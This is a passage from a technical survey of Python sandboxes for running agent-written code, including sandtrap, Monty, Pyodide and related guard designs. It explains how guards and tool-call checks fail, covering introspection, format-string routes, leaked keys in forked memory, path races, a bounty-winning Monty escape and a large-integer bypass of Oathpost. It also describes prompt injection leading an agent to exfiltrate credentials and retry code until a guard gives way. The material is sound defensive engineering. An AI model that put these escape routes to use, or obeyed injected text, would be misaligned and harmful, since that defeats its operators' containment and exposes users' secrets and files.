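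agex's *Security Model* describes two more replacements. The `format` method accepts templates that insert a named value but refuses templates that read an attribute, a gap that RestrictedPython's maintainers had to close more than once. The built-in `type` returns a placeholder, which code can use to check or create values but not for introspection.

### Ticks and the timeout

sandtrap has two limits for code that doesn't stop. This is the documentation's example, slightly shortened:

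```python
policy = Policy(timeout=5.0, tick_limit=100_000)
script = 'total = sum(range(10))\nprint(f"total = {total}")'

with sandbox(policy) as sb:
    result = sb.exec(script)
```

Afterwards `result.stdout` contains the printed text, `total = 45`, and `result.namespace` contains the variable `total`. `result.ticks` is 2, one for the call to `sum` and one for the call to `print`. In sandtrap 0.1.0 the same script used three ticks, because the call to `range` also counted.

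The rewriter makes this possible by adding a counter to the script. With invented names, the rewritten script might look like this:

```python
total = _tick(sum)(range(10))
_tick(print)(f"total = {total}")
```

`_tick` adds one to the count, raises an exception if the count exceeds the limit, and otherwise returns the function it received. If a script calls a function in an endless loop, call number 100,001 fails. The count doesn't depend on the machine's speed, so a script that stays within the limit on a fast laptop will also stay within it on a busy server.

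Like the operation count in smolagents, ticks don't limit how long a single call can run. `sum(range(10**12))` would use one tick and run for hours. The example mentions only function calls, and if sandtrap counts nothing else, the loop `while True: pass` would never reach the limit. The timeout is meant for such cases, but within a single process it may not be able to stop the long sum, because Python responds to a timer only between bytecode instructions and the whole sum runs in compiled C code during one instruction. If the script runs in a separate process, the host program can have the operating system end that process at any moment.

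### Redirected files

For files, sandtrap relies on run-time patching. A companion package, monkeyfs, replaces `open`, `os.listdir`, `os.stat` and more than 30 other standard functions with versions that use a file system of the host's choice:

| File system | Effect |
|---|---|
| `VirtualFS` | Keeps files in a Python dictionary instead of on the disk |
| `IsolatedFS` | Uses real files, but only those in one directory |
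| `ReadOnlyFS` | Wraps another file system and refuses every write |
| `MountFS` | Sends each path to one of several file systems, depending on how the path begins |

With `VirtualFS`, a script that opens `data.csv` for writing creates an entry in the dictionary. If it then lists the root directory, it gets only `data.csv`. A faulty script can overwrite everything it finds there without changing the user's documents.

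The dictionary can also be a versioned store with commit and rollback. If a script stops halfway, the host program can then restore the virtual files to their earlier state, but rollback doesn't undo any other changes. In STELP, whoever builds the tools is responsible for this kind of recovery.

The patches affect only code that runs inside monkeyfs's `patch` block. The host program can keep using the real disk, and two agents in the same process can have different file systems at the same time.

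Like other run-time patches, these don't intercept files that a library opens from C, a limitation also documented for pyfakefs, a similar testing tool. This matters for agex because the data-table preset in agex 0.14.0 gives the agent pandas, NumPy and pyarrow, and pyarrow can read and write files from its own C++ code. Patching Python functions therefore wouldn't be enough to confine pyarrow.

### Three isolation settings

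sandtrap's `isolation` setting determines what remains if the rewriting fails:

| Setting | Where the code runs | What still protects the host after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| `"none"` (default) | In the host's process | Nothing |
| `"process"` | In a separate process | The host's memory is separate, and the host survives a crash of the worker process |
| `"kernel"` | In a separate process with kernel restrictions | In addition, the kernel confines file access to one directory, filters system calls and blocks the network unless the policy allows it |

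With `"none"`, code that escapes the guards can read the host's passwords and delete the user's files. It can also undo monkeyfs's patches and reset the tick counter, because both are ordinary Python objects in the same memory. Even harmless code can end the whole application if it triggers a crash in a compiled library.

`"process"` mainly protects against such crashes. The worker still runs with the user's permissions, so escaped code can delete the same files and contact the same servers as before. Only `"kernel"` restricts what escaped code can do to the rest of the computer.

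### seccomp, Landlock and Seatbelt

Every program has to go through the kernel to open a file, connect to a server or start another program, so a check there applies however the request came about. According to course notes from MIT CSAIL, the weakness of putting the check in a library instead, for example by allowing `printf` and denying `write`, is that nothing isolates the library from the program using it. monkeyfs has the same weakness.

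On Linux, sandtrap combines two kernel mechanisms. One of them, seccomp, runs a small filter on each system call, and the filter can allow the call, make it fail or end the process. The filter receives the call's number and raw arguments. When a call opens a file, the path argument is an address in the process's memory, and the filter can't read what is stored there. seccomp can therefore block whole kinds of operation, such as starting a program, but it can't allow access to one file while blocking access to another.

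Landlock restricts access to files. A process gives the kernel a list of directories and what it may do in each, and the kernel applies that list to the process and every program it starts. According to the documentation for OpenParallax, another agent tool, Landlock has existed since Linux 5.13 and needs no administrator rights. Linux 6.7 added Landlock rules for network connections.

According to the documentation of sandtrace, a tool for examining untrusted packages, a process can tighten its seccomp and Landlock restrictions but never relax them. Escaped code therefore can't switch them off, though it could switch off a Python guard.

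Seatbelt does both jobs on macOS. The host describes the permitted operations in a profile, and the kernel enforces it. In sandkasten, a sandbox for both systems, the new process applies the profile to itself just before it starts the restricted program. sandtrap lists no equivalent for Windows. On Windows, OpenParallax restricts starting programs but does not restrict access to files or the network.

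Suppose a flaw in the rewriting lets a script call the real `os.remove` on a file in the user's home directory. Python passes the request to the kernel, where the seccomp filter probably allows it, since scripts may need to delete their own files. Landlock then blocks it because the file is outside the permitted directory, and the script gets a `PermissionError`.

Under `"kernel"`, the script can still destroy everything in its own directory. sandtrap also creates the worker by forking, which gives the new process a copy of the host's memory. Another sandbox, sandlock, deliberately uses this copied memory to let many workers share one loaded model. But if the host has an access key in memory when it forks, escaped code in the worker may be able to find the key. The code can't send the key over a blocked network, but it can print it, and the output goes back to the agent.

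The channel back to the host is itself a risk. According to Fil-C, a project for making C programs memory-safe, sandboxes have "holes by design" because the restricted program has to exchange messages with more privileged ones. sandtrap can use Python's pickle format to keep functions, classes and variables between turns, which may expose the host in the same way as smolagents' remote executor. An attacker who knows of a kernel bug could also escape directly.

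Portmod, a package manager for game modifications, also uses both layers, but at different times. It loads a package's description with RestrictedPython, which gives the code no access to files. Installing the package requires file access, so Portmod then switches to an operating-system sandbox. sandtrap's `"kernel"` setting applies both layers to the same script.

### The walled garden

sandtrap's developer describes it as a "walled garden" for cooperative code, such as scripts written by agents, and says that it isn't meant for adversarial input. agex's *Security Model* uses the same image but promises a little more. Its goal is to prevent common and foreseeable errors, "both accidental and malicious", though it doesn't offer agex as a substitute for a virtual machine when the code is fully untrusted.

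The argument for accepting weaker protection is convenience. Many agent frameworks require a wrapper function for each thing the agent may do, with inputs and outputs in JSON. In agex's earlier interface, one line, `agent.module(pd)`, made pandas available, and the agent could return a table, a chart or even a function as an ordinary Python object. In an example from ashenfad's *Meet Agex*, the developer asks an agent for a function that recognises prime numbers and then calls it like any other function. The boundary around a virtual machine would get in the way of this sharing.

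agex's *The Big Picture* adds that the allow-list is mainly there to guide the model. An agent that can use only a few relevant functions is less likely to get lost than one with a whole computer, and security is a welcome "side-effect". This seems right for small lists. For large ones the two aims pull apart, because a function can be both useful and dangerous. An agent that analyses tables will often need `read_csv`, which can also read files that the agent has no business with. Agenta had the same difficulty with NumPy.

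The convenience also depends on objects that don't fit well into a separate process. agex 0.14.0 is advertised as letting agents work with "your live objects, not copies", with a real pool of database connections as the example. A host can copy a table into a worker process, but not an open connection. The host would have to keep the connection and carry out the worker's requests, and the kernel's limits on the worker don't restrict what those requests do to the database. If an agent returns a function and the host calls it in its own process, the function runs outside the worker's restrictions, and only the rewriting still protects the host.

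Neither sandtrap's package descriptions nor agex's documentation includes performance measurements, such as how much the rewriting slows a script or how long a restricted worker takes to start, so developers can't tell from them how much slower the safer setting would be. There is also little evidence about how well the rewriting withstands attacks. DepScope's *sandtrap* (2026), an automated summary from 30 April, lists no known vulnerabilities, but it also shows one maintainer and gives the package no points for popularity. RestrictedPython's flaws emerged over many years of use and review, which sandtrap hasn't had.

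### When a cooperative agent reads hostile text

The argument assumes that code is cooperative if the developer's own agent wrote it. This is reasonable as long as the agent reads only what the developer and trusted colleagues have written. Hermetic is a similar sandbox that runs inside the Python process. Its *Threat Model* makes the same assumption and lists models that misbehave without malice among the cases Hermetic is good for. It also states that Hermetic is "not a security boundary".

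Prompt injection can make the same agent write an attacker's code. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes both situations. In one, an agent asked to help with a GitHub login reads a file of passwords to save the user a step. In the other, an agent follows a request in an incoming security report to paste in the user's cloud credentials. A simple guard would stop each agent's first attempt to read a secret file. The helpful agent will probably then ask the user what to do, but the other may keep trying different code until something works.

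Projects that start from this danger defend against a different adversary. claude-sandbox's *Threat model* defines the threat as an attack that arrives in a prompt, file or tool result the developer didn't write. NanoClaw's *Security model*, for an agent that answers messages in chat groups, assumes that prompt injection "eventually succeeds" and aims to leave a compromised agent with nothing to steal.

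agex's own examples include this kind of input. In one, an agent defines a task that classifies customer reviews as positive, negative or mixed. Any customer can write a review, so any customer can put text in front of a model that answers by writing code.

The argument for a walled garden therefore holds for an agent that analyses a company's own sales figures, but not for one that reads reviews, emails or web pages. For the second kind, a developer should use at least sandtrap's `"kernel"` setting, with the network off and no access keys in the host's memory. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that a sandbox can't make up for weaknesses in any service that the sandboxed program can reach, which would include a live database. If the agent needs one, the developer can limit the damage by giving the agent an account that can only read the tables it needs.

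## Monty and WebAssembly: a runtime that cannot reach the host

RestrictedPython, safepyrun and sandtrap all run the agent's code on CPython, which can delete files and start programs, and try to stop the code from doing so. The alternative is to leave the source unchanged and run it on a runtime that lacks those abilities. Pydantic's Monty is a separate interpreter for a subset of Python. According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, the interpreter contains nothing that acts on the host directly. Pyodide keeps CPython but compiles it to WebAssembly, a binary format for programs that run inside a browser or another host program.

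### Host functions

Monty parses the source, compiles it to its own bytecode and runs that in a virtual machine written in Rust. The submitted code works with Monty's own strings, lists and functions, whereas smolagents' tree interpreter handles real Python objects in the host's process. Introspection can't lead to the real `os` module because Monty doesn't contain it. When code requests a file operation through Monty's own `os` module, Monty pauses and passes a description of the operation to the host program instead of performing it, and the host program controls what happens next.

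In the file-deletion script from the first section, `import os` would succeed, and the script would then fail at `open` unless the host had supplied a file. To let an agent delete files, the developer can write a function for that purpose:

```python
def delete_file(path: str) -> None:
    if not may_delete(path):
        raise PermissionError("policy forbids deleting this file")
    os.remove(path)

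with Monty() as pool:
    with pool.checkout() as session:
        session.feed_run(
            "delete_file('notes.txt')",
            external_lookup={"delete_file": delete_file},
        )
```

When the script calls `delete_file`, Monty pauses, the host runs the function with the host's full permissions, and Monty continues with the result. The guard function `_call` in the first section made the same check, but a script could look for other ways to delete the file. In Monty, there are no other ways unless the developer adds them. A script can also read the clock and get random numbers by default, but the developer can turn both off.

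The host can delay its answer to a call. With `feed_start` instead of `feed_run`, it receives the function's name and arguments and can show them to a person before resuming the script. Pydantic (2026) gives an example in which the host saves the paused script as bytes and resumes it in a fresh session. The script keeps its earlier results while it waits, so it doesn't have to repeat actions it has already taken, unlike a corrected program under STELP, which might have to.

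Monty doesn't check where a saved script came from. Someone who can alter a saved script's bytes can change its limits or make it request different host functions, so the host program should sign the saved bytes or keep them in trusted storage.

### Objects and directories

The host can also give a script access to one of its own objects through a wrapper. In an example from *Security Model*, the object is a bank account with an owner, a balance and two methods, `withdraw` and `close`:

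```python
wrapper = ClassInstance(
    account,
    eager_attrs={"owner", "balance"},
    allowed_methods={"withdraw"},
)
```

The script can read the two attributes and call `withdraw`, but it can't call `close`. Both lists are empty by default. If a permitted method returns another host object, the call fails unless the developer has chosen a wrapper for that object too. django-moo's guard applies a similar rule to modules.

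Pydantic warns that Monty can't make the supplied functions safe. In the example, `withdraw` subtracts whatever amount it receives, so `withdraw(-30)` would add 30 to the balance. Likewise, a host function that fetches any web address would give the script access to the whole network.

The developer can give a script access to files by mounting a directory, which the script sees under a virtual path such as `/data`. Monty opens the real directory once and performs every file operation relative to it, so the script cannot use `..` or a symbolic link to reach files outside it.

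Repy, a subset of Python 2.5.4, used the same principle in 2010. *Retaining Sandbox Containment Despite Bugs in Privileged Memory-Safe Code* (Cappos, Dadgar and colleagues, 2010) describes its sandbox, built for a research network of thousands of donated computers. Cappos and colleagues had counted about 1,800 calls to native code across some 500 objects in Java's standard libraries, and wanted far less code whose flaws could let an attacker escape. They therefore kept the trusted kernel small and ran most of the standard library outside it, with no more permissions than an ordinary program.

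Repy checked that a program used only permitted syntax, then ran it with the functions it was given. One module could give another its function `safe_removefile` under the name `removefile`, and the second module had no way to reach the original `removefile`. Repy copied lists and other changeable arguments so that a program couldn't alter them after they were checked. But it still ran on ordinary Python, so, unlike Monty, it depended on its syntax check.

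### Limits on memory and time

Pydantic's *Resource Limits* lists the limits a developer can set for each session. If the memory limit is 10 million bytes, `[0] * 100_000_000` raises a `MemoryError`. Monty estimates the size of many results before computing them, so `'x' * 10**12` fails without using up the machine's memory.

The time limit counts only the time Monty spends running code. Time spent waiting for a host function doesn't count, so a slow database doesn't use up the limit. A separate limit of 1,000 requests to the host per session stops scripts from repeating such calls forever.

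Monty checks the time only at certain points, and a long built-in operation may not reach one. The host therefore ends the process running the script, by default one second after the limit expires.

The limits on memory and running time are off unless the developer sets them. After a limit stops a script, Monty's memory may be in an inconsistent state, but the session still accepts code and may appear to work. Pydantic tells developers to discard the session.

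### Worker processes

Monty originally ran inside the host program's process. By August 2026 Pydantic had moved it to separate worker processes, as Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* explains. A crash now ends only the worker. Workers start with no environment variables, which many programs use to store access keys. Unlike sandtrap's workers, they also don't inherit a copy of the host's memory.

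The host treats every message from a worker as untrusted, in case submitted code has taken the worker over. By default one worker serves 1,000 sessions before the host replaces it, so a compromised worker could see other users' data. A developer whose users don't trust each other should set that number to 1.

Monty adds no container or system-call filter around the worker, so code that broke out of the interpreter would have the worker's operating-system permissions, usually the user's own. Pydantic also supports running workers on another machine, where an escape doesn't reach the machine that runs the agent.

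### What the bounty programme found

In spring 2026 Pydantic put a secret inside a public Monty server and offered money to anyone who could read it. About 650 addresses sent almost 1.5 million requests. According to Pydantic's account, someone got the secret in less than 48 hours and received $5,000. Monty could free an object that was still in use, which let submitted code run arbitrary code outside the interpreter's control. Version 0.0.16 fixed this bug. Pydantic paid another $300 for a weakness in the contest's virtual file system that wasn't enough to get the secret.

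Rust's compiler normally prevents this kind of memory error. Pydantic had bypassed the compiler's checks in a few marked places where following them would have made the interpreter slower and more complicated. A bug in Monty's memory clean-up then broke an assumption that the code in those places relied on. The developers used the marks to find all such places and review them again, but they acknowledged that the design of the clean-up code didn't rule out similar bugs.

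The second round began at the end of May, with Hugging Face among the sponsors. Participants reported crashes and problems with resource limits, but nobody escaped and Pydantic paid nothing. For the third round, in August, Pydantic offered up to $20,000. It also offered payment for getting out of a mounted directory and a partial bounty for crashing the server that manages the workers. *Agent Sandboxes*, a Pydantic product page from November, mentions the third round but doesn't give a result. Pydantic now has a continuous bounty and asks people to report flaws privately through a security advisory. Its security page doesn't state the amounts.

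Two months of attempts without an escape is a better record than most Python sandboxes have, but it is still the kind of evidence that Anderson distrusted. Monty has also kept changing. Version 1.7.0 came out on 24 November, almost three months after the last round, and contestants can't have tested any code added after that round.

### How much of Python Monty supports

In Pydantic's first description, Monty had four standard modules and did not support classes, `match` or `with`. Pydantic's *Limitations* shows that by late November 2026 Monty supported all three and had 32 standard modules, including `json`, `re`, `datetime` and `csv`. Most of these modules are incomplete. `socket`, `subprocess` and `ctypes` are missing on purpose because they would breach the sandbox, while others, such as `enum`, may not exist yet.

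Before running any code, Monty rejects programs that contain `yield`, `del`, an `async for` loop or a decorator on a method. A model can usually rewrite such code. A few differences from standard Python are more troublesome because they raise no error. For example, Monty ignores a class's `__bool__` method, so an `if` statement can take the wrong branch. Willison (2026) had Claude Code examine the May release and reported in *pydantic-monty investigation* that unsupported features generally produced clean errors.

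The subset seems to be enough for scripts that mainly call tools. In October 2026, Pydantic compared ordinary tool calls with code running in Monty, using eight models and five applications built with its own agent library. On long tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded 64% of the time with tool calls and 94% with code. Six other models also did better with code, and Muse Wonder solved every task both ways. The test provides little evidence about data analysis, for which models usually rely on libraries that Monty can't load.

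### Pyodide and WebAssembly

A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can't read or write outside it. It has no system calls, only the functions that the program running it (the embedder) provides. If the embedder provides no function for opening a network connection, the WebAssembly program can't open one.

Pyodide runs CPython under these rules. It keeps files in memory by default, so if the embedder had put a `notes.txt` there, the file-deletion script would run to the end but delete only that copy, not the user's own. Submitted code can use introspection to reach any module, but none of those modules has more access than the embedder gave the whole program. Even a memory bug in CPython, such as the one in `except*` that let code bypass RestrictedPython's guards, would corrupt only the memory inside the sandbox. Code could escape only through a flaw in the WebAssembly engine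 or in one of the embedder's functions.

NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* uses Pyodide to move generated code off the server. A user asks for a chart, a model writes the Python, and the server puts that code in a web page. The user's browser runs it, so hostile code can't reach the server's files or another user's session. But Pyodide lets Python call JavaScript, so the code may still read what is on the same page. The developer should keep private data off that page.

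Pyodide supports far more libraries than Monty. Its installer, micropip, can load packages written only in Python and many that contain C code, as long as the C code has been compiled for WebAssembly. An import fails if the package isn't available.

Willison (2026) wanted a sandbox for plug-ins to his own database tools, as he explains in *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*. According to the most recent advice he could find, Pyodide runs only in a browser or in Node.js, so Python applications on a server can't easily use it. A WebAssembly sandbox for Python needs a complete interpreter inside it, because functions such as `eval` can create new code at any time. Willison chose MicroPython, a small interpreter for microcontrollers, and had a coding agent build the package.

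His first version lost all its variables at the end of each script. He fixed this by having a program inside the sandbox call a host function that waits for the next piece of code, so the interpreter keeps running. The package is an alpha release, and MicroPython includes only a small part of Python's standard library.

### Start-up times

In its first article on Monty, Pydantic compared how long each method takes to start:

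| Method | Start-up time |
|---|---|
| Monty | 0.004 ms |
| Docker container | 195 ms |
| Cloud sandbox | about 1,000 ms or more |
| Pyodide | 2,800 ms |

The figure for Monty was measured when it still ran inside the host's process. Checking the script's types before running it raised the figure to 4.8 milliseconds. Pydantic now promises that its hosted version of Monty will start "in milliseconds".

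These differences matter less for a single task than for a service that runs thousands of short scripts. In the same article, an agent using Monty took 9.1 seconds to compare the weather in two cities, and presumably spent most of that time waiting for the model. Starting a Docker container would have added about 2% to the total, and starting Pyodide about 31%. Pydantic's hosted version is meant for short scripts and allows each run 50 milliseconds of processor time.

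### The trade against rewriting

With rewriting, a developer must trust the transformer, CPython and every library function that the policy allows. With Monty, the trusted code is the interpreter and the functions the developer supplied. *Security Model* identifies memory management and the code for mounted directories as the parts of the interpreter that need the most careful review. With Pyodide, the trusted code is the WebAssembly engine and the embedder's functions. These boundaries are much clearer than the one rewriting provides, but neither an interpreter nor a WebAssembly engine is small enough to meet Anderson's requirement of complete testing.

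The drawback is that scripts can't work directly with the host's objects and libraries. Under safepyrun, a model can call any registered method on a table already in the user's notebook. Pyodide can run pandas, but the host has to copy the table into the sandbox first. Monty can't load pandas, so the developer would have to wrap the table and list each permitted method, or write a host function for each calculation.

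Pydantic ran into this with Beautiful Soup, a library for reading web pages. To let a script search a page, Pydantic's developers wrote a replacement class that parsed the HTML again each time the script called a method. They called the approach "uglier than it should be", and Monty's object wrappers have since made some of this work unnecessary. For agents that install packages or run build tools, Pydantic recommends a container or a virtual machine instead of Monty.

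## Which operations are intercepted, and what a guard function must check

The six systems intercept different operations, so a script that fails under one may finish under another. The table below shows RestrictedPython with the guards and basic built-ins that come with it, STELP with the configuration that the *STELP* paper gives for its safety test, and the others with their default settings. The safepyrun column describes version 0.2.11.

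"Refused" means submitted code can't perform the operation, and "checked" means a guard function allows or refuses each case. "Redirected" means the code gets a substitute or a function of the host program. "Refused (import)" means only the import rule blocks the operation, so allowing a suitable library also allows the operation. Blank cells mark uncertain cases.

| Operation | RestrictedPython | STELP | smolagents | safepyrun | sandtrap | Monty |
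|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an attribute or item | Checked | | Checked | Not covered | Checked (attributes) | Checked (host objects) |
| Change an object in memory | Checked | | | Not covered | | |
| Call a function | Not covered | Checked | Checked | Checked (native libraries) | Checked (count only) | Redirected (host functions) |
| Import a module | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
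| `eval`, `exec`, `compile` | | Refused (`eval`, `exec`) | Refused (`exec`) | Refused | | Redirected (`eval`, `exec`); refused (`compile`) |
| Files | Refused (`open`) | Refused | | Checked (writes) | Redirected | Redirected |
| Network | Refused (import) | Refused (import) | Refused (import) | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Start another program | Refused (import) | | Refused | Refused | Refused (import) | Refused |
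| Introspection | Refused | | Checked | Not covered | Redirected (`type`) | Partly refused |
| String formatting | Refused (`format`) | | | Not covered | Checked | |
| Loops or memory | Checked (`for` loops) | Checked (loops, time) | Checked (loops, time) | | Checked (calls, time) | Checked (if set) |

Imports are the only operation that all six systems check, and in several of them the import rule must also block scripts from accessing the network. The table covers only submitted code. Inside an allowed Python library, the only checks that still apply are safepyrun's audit hooks and sandtrap's patched file functions.

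### Attributes, calls and changes to objects

An unguarded attribute read can expose a password stored on an object or lead, through introspection, to the interpreter's internals. The guard must check the object, the attribute's name and the value returned, because an attribute with a harmless name can hold a dangerous module. Calls to `getattr` must be guarded too, and django-moo has a second guard for them. Item reads and writes need a similar check, because dictionaries can also hold internal names.

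Monty leaves out many of the features that introspection needs. According to Pydantic's *Built-in functions*, Monty has no `globals`, `vars` or `dir`, and reading `__class__` from a list or a string raises an error. A script can call a list's `append` method but can't store the method in a variable or pass it to another function.

A write guard protects data that the host program will use later, such as a price in a shared record. The guard needs the object, the attribute or key, and the new value. Methods such as `append` and `update` also change objects, so guarding assignments alone isn't enough.

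A call guard needs the function and every argument, whether the script passes them by position or by keyword. For example, `os.remove("notes.txt")` and `os.remove(path="notes.txt")` delete the same file. The optional argument `dir_fd` makes Python look for a relative path in another directory, so a guard that ignores it may check the wrong file.

Formatting templates can read attributes that don't appear in the syntax tree. In *Be Careful with Python’s New-Style String Format*, Ronacher (2016) reported that `str.format` could get around the sandbox of Jinja, the template language he maintained. He released a fix the same day. RestrictedPython's `safer_getattr` refuses `format` on strings, but the maintainers had to close other routes to the formatting code in 2023. A correct guard either sends each attribute or item lookup in a template through the ordinary guards or rejects templates that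 contain any. Sandtrap rejects templates that contain attribute lookups.

### Imports and code created at run time

An import can give a script access to everything in a module. The guard should compare the full dotted name with an allow-list, because a harmless package can have a dangerous submodule. Monty looks up each import in a list of modules supplied by the host and, according to Pydantic's *Security Model*, never consults the host's import system. If the module isn't on the list, Monty looks for a file of that name among those the script can already read, and runs it under the same limits as the submitted code.

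A rewriting system must either refuse `eval` and `exec` or replace them with versions that rewrite the source text they receive before running it. Monty can safely offer both functions because its own interpreter compiles that text and runs it under the same limits as the calling code.

### A guard for opening files

A file guard stops code from reading private files and from overwriting or deleting useful ones. Hermetic's *Filesystem Guard* lists five functions that can open a file and 31 others that can create, copy, change, move or delete files and folders. One of the five, `os.open`, takes numeric flags instead of a mode such as `"w"`, so Hermetic checks whether any flag permits writing. Libraries such as pandas and matplotlib add their own methods for saving tables and charts, and safepyrun has helpers that check where these methods save, according to PyPI's description of version 0.2.11.

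With so many ways in, one shared check is easier to maintain than a separate one for each function. Monty resolves all paths in a single place. The following pseudocode lets a script read files in `/work/data` and nowhere else:

```
allowed = ["work", "data"]
folder  = open_directory("/work/data")     # once, before the script starts

guarded_open(path, mode):
    if mode is not "read":
        refuse
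    parts = split(collapse(absolute(path)))     # removes "." and ".."
    if parts does not begin with allowed:       # compares whole names
        refuse
    file = open_inside(folder, parts after allowed)
    if file is not an ordinary file:
        close file and refuse
    return file

    # if any step raises an error: refuse
```

`open_inside` looks for the file relative to the folder that the host has already opened, and fails if a symbolic link leads out of it. On Linux, the system call `openat2` can enforce this. Here is what the guard does with five paths:

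| Path | Result |
|---|---|
| `/work/data/sales.csv` | Opens the file |
| `/work/secrets.txt` | Refuses, because the second name is not `data` |
| `/work/database/users.csv` | Refuses, although the path begins with the characters `/work/data` |
| `/work/data/../secrets.txt` | Refuses, because the path collapses to `/work/secrets.txt` |
| `/work/data/latest.csv`, a link to a file in another folder | Passes the comparison of names, but `open_inside` refuses |

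Pydantic's *Filesystem Access* warns about the third case and says that normalizing a path and checking its prefix doesn't protect against links or against changes made between the check and the operation. If a guard approves a path and Python then looks it up again, another process could replace the file in between. The pseudocode avoids this by opening the file first, then checking and returning that same open file. Pydantic's *Filesystem and sandbox boundary* describes the same approach for special files such as pipes, which Monty opens without waiting so that they can't block the host.

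The toy `_call` guard from the first section has this weakness because it approves a path and then passes it to `os.remove`. A safer version would delete the file relative to the opened folder. An audit hook can't do this because it can only allow or refuse Python's own operation, not replace it. The gap between approval and deletion hardly matters for a mistaken script, but it does matter if hostile code can start a second thread or process.

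Monty's strictness has drawbacks. It refuses a link that gives its target as an absolute path, even if the target is inside the permitted folder. Because it removes `..` before following any links, a path that combines the two can lead to a different file than in standard Python.

Each file should also have only one access rule. If a folder is writable but a folder inside it is read-only, a script may be able to write to the inner folder by going through the outer one. Monty therefore rejects overlapping folders before it runs any code.

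A permitted write can also do harm later, because development tools automatically run or read files such as `Makefile`, `conftest.py` and the scripts in `.git/hooks`. Pydantic advises developers to give scripts write access only to directories without code or configuration files. By default, Monty keeps a script's changes in memory and discards them when the run ends.

### Network connections

A script with network access can send private data to an outsider or contact internal services that outsiders can't reach. The simplest guard refuses every connection, as sandtrap does unless the policy enables the network. If a script needs particular sites, the guard usually has a list of permitted host names. But the computer connects to a numeric address, which it gets from a name server, and whoever controls the name can change the address.

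The guard should look up the hostname once, check the address, and connect to that address without a second lookup. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes a proxy that does this. The proxy also refuses unusual numeric spellings such as `127.1`, a short form of an address for the local machine, because programs may interpret them differently.

A permitted site can also redirect a request to another address, and many libraries follow redirects automatically. The guard should turn off automatic redirects and check each new address as if the script had requested it.

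In Docker's *Default security posture*, sandboxes for AI agents block web traffic unless a rule permits it, and also block private and local addresses. They block all other protocols, including direct DNS queries. Such a query can leak data even if no connection follows, because the name in it may reach an outsider's server.

None of these checks helps if the permitted site accepts data from anyone. If strangers can read what others post there, the guard would also have to check what the script sends.

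### Other programs

A script can escape Python's guards by starting another program. A subprocess guard can check the command and its arguments, but not what the program does afterwards. For example, `make test` runs whatever commands the `Makefile` contains, and the script may have just written that file. Shaw's study excludes the effects of a shell command after a guard has allowed it.

Refusing all other programs is therefore the best default. If an agent needs a few, the host can allow particular programs with particular arguments and run them without a shell, because a shell could interpret part of an argument as another command. Factory's coding agent checks each operation by its file tools before running it, but runs shell commands in an operating-system sandbox with a proxy that filters their network traffic.

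### Time, memory and disk space

An endless loop can occupy a processor, and a single large result can use up the host's memory. Counters such as sandtrap's ticks can't stop a single long call, so the host also needs a timer outside the script's process. RestrictedPython requires `for` loops to get their items through `_getiter_`, where a host could add a counter, but `while` loops don't use this function.

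The limits must also cover work that the host does for the script. When a Monty script requests random bytes, the host holds them in its own memory, which the script's memory limit doesn't cover, so Pydantic's standard Python handler refuses requests above 1 MiB by default. If a developer limits how much a script may write to disk, each new directory counts as 4,096 bytes toward that limit, which prevents the script from creating endless empty directories.

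One of Monty's deadlines restarts whenever the host answers a call, so a loop of quick calls would never reach it. Another covers the whole run but restarts when the host submits more code to the same session. Pydantic therefore leaves the host to limit the session's total resource use.

### SandboxEval

A developer can also test an environment by running code that tries forbidden operations. For this purpose, Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025), in *SandboxEval*, wrote 51 short Python tests, published in April 2025:

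| Behaviour | Tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal information about the computer and its files | 19 | Environment variables, running processes, folder contents |
| Change files or their permissions | 17 | Delete, rename, overwrite, transfer ownership |
| Communicate with the outside | 8 | Web requests, email, cloud storage |
| Perform dangerous operations | 7 | Fill the disk, gain administrator access, shut down the computer |

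Rabin and colleagues ran the tests on Dyff, an open-source platform for evaluating AI systems. Dyff runs uploaded code in a container with limited resources and almost no network access. In the tests, it blocked all outside communication and all dangerous operations. The code could write only to `/tmp`, where Linux keeps temporary files, and `/proc`, where it keeps information about running processes. But the code could read environment variables containing keys and network addresses, so the team reviewed whether the container needed them.

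On an ordinary research laptop, all attempts to communicate externally, restart the computer or shut it down succeeded. This is the more worrying result because Rabin and colleagues had noticed that researchers under deadline pressure often run generated code on their own laptops.

The tests are weaker evidence for the riskiest behaviours because, to avoid damage on Dyff, Rabin and colleagues often checked whether the code had permission for an action or tried a harmless substitute. The suite also has only one test per behaviour. That suits a container, whose limits apply however the code attempts the action, but a guard function that covers `os.remove` could pass a deletion test and still miss `Path.unlink`. Testing a guard function would require a test for each function on Hermetic's list.

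### When the check itself fails

A guard also needs a rule for cases that it can't decide. Shaw's study from November 2026 shows why that rule should be to refuse. Shaw had built Oathpost, a system that checks agents' tool calls against a policy, and tested whether one policy has the same effect at four points:

- a wrapper around each tool, inside the agent's own process
- a gateway in front of a tool server
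- a proxy on the agent's network path
- a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call

All four points get their decisions from the same central service. Shaw used 1,540 test cases to compare the wrapper's results with those from the other three points, wherever a point could handle the case. The results matched in all 1,865 comparisons. In five further cases, each with a very large integer, the hook produced no decision.

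The policy limited this number to 100, so the service would have refused all five calls. But the hook first converted each request to JSON to measure its size, and its JSON package rejects integers of 2^53 or more. The hook handled this error as if the request were too large, and did not check the request with the service.

With the strict setting, the hook then refused the call without recording a decision. With the default setting, it gave no verdict, and the call went on to the coding agent's own permission check. An attacker who could influence the agent's arguments could therefore keep Oathpost from applying its policy to a call by adding one large number.

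Shaw tested this failure without a real coding agent, so it's unclear how often such a call would have run. The study covers only one system, built and tested by the same person, so it can't show how common such defects are. But the policy and the central service were both correct, and the defect was in a preliminary step with its own assumption about valid input. Guard functions have many steps like this, such as splitting a web address or resolving a path.

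An exception in a guard function stops the operation if the guard hasn't performed it yet, so a guard can refuse it by raising one. A developer can undo this protection by catching the exception, logging it and carrying on with the operation, perhaps so that a faulty guard doesn't interrupt users.

A guard function should also refuse a call when information it needs for a check is missing. Oathpost's service allowed calls that arrived without a network destination, because it treated the rule about permitted destinations as not applicable. An operator's list of permitted hosts would not have restricted where those calls went. Factory, by contrast, blocks tools whose actions it can't check.

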